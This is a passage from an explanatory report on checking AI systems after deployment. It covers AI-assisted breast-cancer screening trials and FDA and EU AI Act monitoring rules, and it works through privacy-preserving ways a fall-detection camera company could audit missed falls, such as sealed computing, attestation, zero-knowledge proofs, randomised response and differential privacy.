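The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse, but not that it reduced interval cancers. Even with more than 100,000 women, there were only about 175 interval cancers, too few for a precise comparison.

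The evidence on sensitivity was stronger, because a difference that large would be unlikely by chance. Sensitivity was higher for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue. This makes it less likely that the AI merely found more early growths that might never have become dangerous.

A newer version of Transpara had been on sale for about a year when these results appeared. An outcome that takes years to measure may therefore describe a model that hospitals have already replaced. Testing on case sets is faster, but it can't measure how radiologists behave when they work with the AI.

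Britain is planning to collect similar evidence on a much larger scale. The University of Glasgow's *Can AI support breast cancer screening?* describes a trial of several AI systems with 660,000 women, due to start in autumn 2025. The trial follows the Aberdeen study and a later live test there, called GEMINI, in which Mia helped find 11 more cancers, an increase of 10.4%. The UK's screening committee doesn't yet recommend AI for the national programme. If the new trial follows women for a full British screening cycle, the full count of interval cancers among those screened in 2026 won't be known until 2029.

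### Normal scans that no radiologist reads

Every mammogram in MASAI still had at least one human reader. Radiologists could save more time if software cleared the most obviously normal scans by itself. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points out that radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

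The Norwegian data show what could go wrong. Suppose a hospital let Transpara clear every screening with a score of 7 or less. That would remove about 68% of the reading. These are the cancers that would have been among the cleared mammograms:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Screenings cleared | 80,136 | 80,483 |
| Cancers that radiologists found at screening | 32 | 10 |
| Interval cancers | 61 | 67 |

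The interval cancers would have gone undetected at screening anyway, because the radiologists missed them too. The additional harm would come from the 32 or 10 cancers that the radiologists caught. With the new version, that is about one cancer per 8,000 cleared screenings.

Larsen and colleagues could count those cancers only because radiologists had read every mammogram. The same was true of ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in which AI alone led to the detection of 98% as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval, 93% to 104%). Once nobody reads the scans that the AI clears, the hospital needs another way to find the cancers it missed.

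The hospital could have a radiologist check a random 5% of the mammograms cleared by the new version, about 4,000 in total, but there would be only a 40% chance that the sample included even one of the 10 cancers. The hospital could instead watch for a rise in interval cancers. If all 10 came to light before the next screening, the number of these cancers in the cleared group would rise from 67 to 77, barely more than chance variation. With the old version, the number would rise from 61 to 93, a clear warning. However, these figures cover ten years of screening at two centres, so a single hospital would have to wait a very long time to see comparable numbers.

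Whenever doctors diagnose cancer in a woman whose last mammogram the software cleared, the hospital can also review that mammogram. This won't give a quick error rate, but radiologists can see what the software missed and add the case to a test set.

### Monitoring after approval in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves AI devices for sale but hasn't finalised its general guidance on how suppliers should manage them afterwards. It published a draft in January 2025. In October 2026, it made finishing the guidance a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

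At the end of 2024, the FDA finalized its recommendations for change control plans, which let a supplier update its model without a new approval. According to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), the supplier must describe how it will collect data and retrain the model, and set up quality monitoring in real use.

The FDA is still asking how such monitoring should work. In September 2025, it invited comments on how to detect a decline in a device's performance, including through changes in its inputs and outputs (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). Industry groups replied that existing quality controls, such as complaint handling, were suitable (RAPS, *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*). But a patient with a missed cancer has no reason to complain until much later. In August 2026, the agency also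 asked for comments on monitoring devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

Many products reach hospitals with little such evidence. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found a plan for monitoring after deployment in only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices cleared by December 2025 to registered prospective trials. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

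In November 2026, the head of ECRI, an American non-profit organisation, said it had an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in hospitals over time. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that he gave no timetable. He also urged hospitals to decide, before introducing a device, who has the authority to switch it off.

ECRI already collects reports of incidents in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error, investigates them, and shares its findings with whoever reported them. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* encourages departments to notify the college when they start using a new AI device. Incident reports can expose a dangerous fault but, like user reports on social media, they can't give an error rate. A cancer registry is more useful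 for estimating error rates because it can link a diagnosis to an earlier screening.

### Which checks work without stored images

The fall-detection company deletes its images, but it isn't completely cut off from outcomes. Carers follow up its alerts, and some residents go to hospital after a fall. It can therefore still use several of the checks from breast screening:

| Check | What it can catch | Time in breast screening | If images are deleted |
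|---|---|---|---|
| Test object | Faulty equipment | Minutes | Still works |
| Double reading | One reader's misses | Before the woman gets her result | Only if a second model reads the image first |
| Recall rate | Sudden change in a machine, reader or AI | About a month | Still works, using alerts |
| Detection rate | Large loss of sensitivity | About a year | Still works, using confirmed falls |
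| Standard case set | Weak reader or bad update | Hours | Still works, using recorded test falls |
| Interval cancers | Misses shared by all readers | Years | Partly works, using hospital records |

For a test object, the company could put a card with progressively thinner stripes on a wall in each home. Every day, the camera would measure the width of the thinnest stripe it could distinguish and send only that number. A foggy lens would blur the stripes and a curtain would hide them, so the card would reveal two faults that stored test clips miss.

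The company could also copy the accidental experiment in Aberdeen by updating its cameras in four groups of 25,000, a week apart. If the update cut sensitivity from 90% to 70%, confirmed falls in the first group would drop from about 158 a week to about 123. That drop of about 35 is nearly three times the typical variation of 13. If the other 75,000 cameras showed no such drop, the update, rather than a week with fewer falls, would be the likely cause. Updating every camera at once would remove this comparison. If the update tripled the false alarm rate, that would be obvious on the first day.

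The company's test set would be harder to improve than that of PERFORMS, which includes subtle cancers and interval cancers from real screening so readers can practise on the kinds of cases that others have missed. The company has images of the falls its cameras missed only if they happened in a home that had agreed to let it keep footage. For the rest, it would have to guess what made the falls difficult to detect and ask actors to recreate them.

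Hospital records of falls arrive much faster than interval cancers appear, but they are less complete. A missed cancer usually grows until a doctor finds it, while someone who falls and gets up again may leave no record. The company also can't look back at the footage, as the Aberdeen radiologists did. If 30 of 300 falls in the hospital records produced no alert, it wouldn't know how many happened in plain view and how many behind a bed. It would need a better model only for the falls in plain view. For the others, it might need to move the camera.

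## Checking footage without showing it to people

A company that learns from hospital records that its system missed a fall would normally review the footage. If no one at the company may view it, a machine could examine the images, the household could label them, or the camera could lock them until the people concerned agree to open them. In each case the company has to trust someone or something other than its own reviewers.

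| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Whom to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed machine review | Encrypted images | Number of errors | The chip maker and the reviewing model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A secret model and test images | A test score with a proof | Whoever chose and labelled the test images |
| Owner labels | Images or alerts | "Right" or "wrong" | The household |
| Totals with noise | Counts from many homes | An approximate total | Whoever adds the noise |
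| Locked footage | Encrypted images | Nothing, unless the keyholders agree | The keyholders |

### A reviewer inside a sealed computer

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so even the people who run the machine can't read it. The company could run a large vision model there, and each camera could encrypt its images so that only the environment could decrypt them. The model would label each image, and the software would compare the label with the pipeline's verdict and then erase the image. At the end of each day, the company would receive only the number of disagreements.

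In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a system like this for testing language models. The model's owner sends the encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted test, so neither sees what the other sent. The system releases only one overall score and a signed record of the model and test that produced it. Home footage could replace the test questions.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of words), compared with $0.12 on an unsealed graphics card. They think sealed graphics cards could reduce the cost to about five times that of an unsealed card. At that price, if reviewing an image cost as much as processing 100 tokens, the company would pay about $9 a day to review the 14,400 silent verdicts that its risk score marks as suspicious, or about $86,000 a day to review all 144 million.

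The prototype also had too little memory for the full model, so it ran a compressed version. This version answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full model, so a sealed reviewer may be weaker than an ordinary one. Researchers have found ways to attack sealed environments. Running the same audit on chips from several makers would make it harder to pass off a false result, but a flaw in any one of them could expose the footage.

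### How a camera checks a distant machine

Before a camera sends an image, it needs evidence that the sealed software really is the version that erases images. Remote attestation provides this in four steps:

1. The chip computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
2. The camera sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key that leads back to the chip's maker.
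4. The camera checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint on a list of approved software. It sends the image only if both checks succeed.

The random number prevents an impostor from reusing an old answer, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains. The fingerprint identifies the software but doesn't show what it does, so someone still has to inspect the software.

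Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that devices will send data only to servers that can prove they run publicly listed software. Apple can add to this list but can't change existing entries, and outside researchers can inspect the software. Apple also requires that servers keep no data after a request, that staff have no special access while the software runs, and that an attacker can't single out one user.

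Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) objected that attestation gives users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the keys that sign the reports. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an extension to Google's data centres that partly answers this objection. There, attestation for components that could leak user data relies on at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's key shouldn't be enough to fake a report. However, Apple still decides which software its devices accept.

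Google has a similar system called Private AI Compute. Only attested software runs on its trusted machines, administrators can't get into it, and the machines check one another before exchanging data. NCC Group (2025), a security company, spent 100 working days reviewing the system but didn't cover the phone apps or the AMD-based platform that part of the system runs on. Google's new glasses don't use Private AI Compute yet, according to Pogorelec.

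The fall-detection company could also use attestation in the other direction, to check that each camera runs the model file that its auditors approved.

### Proving a test score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. Unlike attestation, it doesn't depend on a chip maker. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) describes how a supplier could use such proofs to show how accurate a model is. The supplier first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, so it can't switch models later. The auditor then sends the test images, and the supplier returns the model's verdict on each, with a proof. The auditor checks the proofs and compares the verdicts with the correct labels.

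*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses zero-knowledge proofs to certify that a secret model reached a stated score on public data. The proved score holds only for that test set. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the test data must be independent of the model if the score is to hold for new data.

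Many of these proofs check a huge sum at a few random points. Suppose the supplier claims that the four values of $h(x,y) = 2x + y + 3xy$, with $x$ and $y$ each 0 or 1, add up to 9. The check has two rounds:

- The supplier sends $q_1(x) = h(x,0) + h(x,1) = 7x + 1$. The auditor confirms that $q_1(0) + q_1(1) = 1 + 8 = 9$ and picks a random $x$, say 5, which gives $q_1(5) = 36$.
- The supplier sends $q_2(y) = h(5,y) = 16y + 10$. The auditor confirms that $q_2(0) + q_2(1) = 10 + 26 = 36$, picks a random $y$, say 3, and checks that $q_2(3)$ and $h(5,3)$ are both 58.

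A supplier who claimed a total of 10 would have to send a false $q_1$. Because two different straight lines meet at most once, a random $x$ from a huge range would almost certainly lead to a contradiction later. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds. Neural networks consist largely of such sums. Real proofs also mask the numbers so that the auditor learns nothing about the weights.

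Checking a proof is usually quick, but producing one is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that the proof has to cover every intermediate value in the calculation, often using numbers about 256 bits long where AI chips use 8 or 16. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, found that GPT-2, a small language model, took 0.09 seconds to produce a response, while an earlier system took 148 seconds to prove it. Their method splits the proof into parts that a 192-core machine can work on at once. For the image model VGG16, this cut the proving time from 67 seconds to 21.

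Two other systems need very different amounts of computing power to generate proofs for vision models. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) used a 64-thread server to generate proofs for many kinds of model, while *Bionetta* (2025) describes a system meant for the user's own device.

| System | Model | Time to prove one image | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | RetinaNet, an object detector | 14.7 hours | 20 minutes |
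| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-50, a classifier | 1.7 hours | 63 seconds |
| *Bionetta* | MobileNetV2, a small classifier | 25 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Sanjaya and colleagues | VGG16, a classifier | 21 seconds | 0.001 seconds |

The table doesn't show which system is best, because the models and machines differ. Proving the results of a test with 300 images of staged falls would take the supplier less than two hours at VGG16's speed and about six months at RetinaNet's. Proving all 144 million of the fleet's daily verdicts would take about 34,000 machines even at VGG16's speed. Proving time has fallen quickly for some language models. Xia and colleagues list a system that proves the output of Gemma 4 31B, a far larger model than GPT-2, at 53 tokens a second on one graphics card.

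The number of test images matters too. To show with 95% confidence that the model's true accuracy isn't more than $\varepsilon$ below the target, Kang and colleagues use a cautious formula:

$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 600 images, which would have cost about $100 to prove with the small model in 2022. For a margin of 1 point, it gives 14,979 images, which would have cost $2,495.

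### A valid proof can accompany a wrong verdict

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs show that a given program ran on given data, but not that its output was true. If a curtain covers the lens, the approved model may correctly compute "no fall" from a dark image, and the proof will be valid even if somebody is lying on the floor.

A proof doesn't show where the data came from. Kang and colleagues point out that someone could enter random or unrelated images unless a trusted source has signed the originals. A chip in the camera could sign each image, but it would do so even if the camera were pointed at a curtain.

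The sealed reviewer has the same limitation, since attestation can't show that its labels are right. To avoid replacing one unchecked model with another, the company can test the reviewer on footage that people may see, such as recordings from the 2,000 consenting households.

Those households have 730 known falls a year, and the pipeline misses about 73 of them. If the reviewer finds 58 of those 73, it catches about 80% of the missed falls. Testing the reviewer on missed falls matters because one that shares the pipeline's weaknesses could do well on falls in general and still find few that the pipeline missed.

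The company also has to know how often the reviewer flags a fall that didn't happen. In the consenting households, people could check only the images it flags. If they found no false flags in 300 million images, which would take 104 days to collect, the rule of three would put the rate below one in 100 million. Across the fleet, that is at most 1.4 false flags a day. If the reviewer flagged an average of 8 silent verdicts a day, between 6.6 and 8 of those would be real falls. At a catch rate of 80%, the pipeline would be missing about 8 to 10 falls a day.

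Nobody would have looked at any footage from the other 98,000 homes. But the estimate assumes that the automated reviewer works as well in those homes as in the ones that volunteered. Correcting its labels with a few human labels on the volunteers' footage wouldn't remove that assumption.

### Labels from the household

People who live with a camera can check some of its outputs without a machine reviewer. The camera could keep an image for an hour, show it on the owner's phone with the question "Is anyone on the floor?" and send the company only the answer.

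If every household labelled one random verdict a day that had raised no alert, the company would find a missed fall about once every 144 days. Asking each evening whether anyone had fallen without an alert would work better, because one answer would cover the whole day. However, some residents would forget, and others might hide a fall because they fear having to move to a care home.

The camera's owner may not be the person in the picture. If a son manages the camera in his mother's bedroom, showing him a random image could invade her privacy more than showing it to a stranger would. The household should agree on who may label which images.

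### Randomised response

Even a one-word answer can be sensitive, because confirming that an alert was right reveals that somebody fell. Randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed for surveys in 1965, lets people plausibly deny their answers. The owner says whether the alert was wrong, and the phone flips the answer with probability 1/4 before sending it. The company never learns which answers the phone flipped.

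Let $\theta$ be the true share of wrong alerts and $\lambda$ the share that the company sees. Then

$$\lambda = \tfrac{3}{4}\theta + \tfrac{1}{4}(1-\theta) = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta, \quad\text{so}\quad \theta = 2\lambda - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Suppose an improved pipeline has 10% wrong alerts. The company would see 30% reported as wrong and recover the true rate as $2 \times 0.3 - 0.5 = 0.1$. But doubling $\lambda$ also doubles its random error. With $n$ reports, the estimate's variance is $4 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 / n = 0.84/n$, compared with $0.1 \times 0.9 / n = 0.09/n$ for honest reports. The company therefore needs about nine times as many reports for the same precision. With 1,000 reports, the 95% interval would be ±5.7 percentage points instead of ±1.9.

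In the current fleet, where 94% of alerts are wrong, the company would need about 15 times as many reports. The protection would be good, because only about one in six reports of a correct alert would be true.

Randomised response doesn't work for rare events. If all 100,000 households used it to answer the evening question about missed falls, the company would receive about 25,005 reports of a missed fall, nearly all of them the result of flipping. The true number for the day is 10, but the company's estimate would typically be off by about 274.

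### Adding noise to totals

The company can get more precise figures if it trusts someone to collect the true answers and add noise only to the total. Without noise, even a total can reveal information about one household. If the fleet had 1,530 alerts yesterday and the fleet without one home had 1,529, that home had an alert.

Differential privacy is a standard way to choose the noise. If one home can change a total by at most $c$, the software adds a random number from a Laplace distribution with scale $c/\varepsilon$. Including or leaving out any one home then changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy but a less accurate total.

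If the company counts at most five alerts per home per day and sets $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise typically changes the daily total by about 7, which is small compared with the total's usual variation of 39. For a street with 20 homes and one alert every three days, however, the noise would hide the real count.

Repeated publication weakens the protection, because the values of $\varepsilon$ add up. A year of daily totals would have a combined $\varepsilon$ of 365, which guarantees practically nothing. To keep the yearly sum at 1, the company would have to add noise of about 2,600 to each day's total, more than the total itself. It could instead publish monthly totals and count at most five alerts per home per month. The noise would then be about 85 on a total of nearly 46,000, but a sudden fault could go unnoticed for weeks. (A sealed environment could watch the exact daily totals and release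 only an occasional noisy result.)

### Footage that opens only after a fall

None of these methods lets an engineer see why the pipeline missed a particular fall. For that, the camera could encrypt its images and delete them after 30 days. At 100 kilobytes per image, this would take 4.3 gigabytes of storage. Keeping a random one in 1,000 images would save space, but would almost never include the fall the company wanted to investigate.

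The camera could use a different key for each hour and split it between the resident and an independent auditor. If the key were 7,305, the camera could give the resident a random number, such as 2,918, and the auditor the difference, 4,387. Neither number alone reveals anything about the key. Real keys are much longer but can be split the same way.

If a hospital confirmed a fall that had raised no alert, the resident and the auditor could combine their numbers and open that hour's images. If one fall in 20 leads to a hospital admission and the pipeline misses one fall in 10, the company could see up to 15 missed falls a month. It would learn whether each happened in plain view or behind a bed, and with permission it could add the images to its test set.

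The resident might be too badly hurt to agree, so the camera could split the key into three shares, one of them for a relative, and any two would open the images. It would draw a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, then give each keyholder a different point on the line. Two points are enough to determine the line and therefore the key, but one point isn't.

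The disadvantage is that the footage still exists. Two keyholders could open it without good reason, or a court could order them to. A company that promises to delete images immediately can't use this method without changing its promise.

### Deletion and logging in EU law

Keeping footage or detailed logs for an audit can conflict with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which generally bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it for their stated purpose. This limit still applies to encrypted images if someone can decrypt them.

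Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to monitor how they work and report serious incidents immediately. These organisations must also keep the systems' automatically generated logs for at least six months, if they control those logs. Article 19, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, sets the same six-month minimum for the systems' providers.

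Both articles make an exception where other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The original Act, as published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, also states that it doesn't affect the GDPR. The two laws therefore don't directly contradict each other, but a company has to decide which records it needs and be able to justify keeping them.

Articles 19 and 26 refer to logs, not to all the images a system has processed. A company could delete images immediately and still log the system's verdicts, software versions and camera faults. But a log of one verdict a minute from one home would hold about 260,000 entries after six months. If the entries include whether anyone was in the room, they show when the resident sleeps and goes out, so the log needs protection too.

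These duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists automatic logging and human oversight among the duties affected. For stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics and employment, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The 2028 date would probably apply to a fall detector if it counts as a high-risk medical device.

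The amendment also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That might help a company check whether its cameras miss more falls among some groups than others, but it doesn't give general permission to keep footage for audits.
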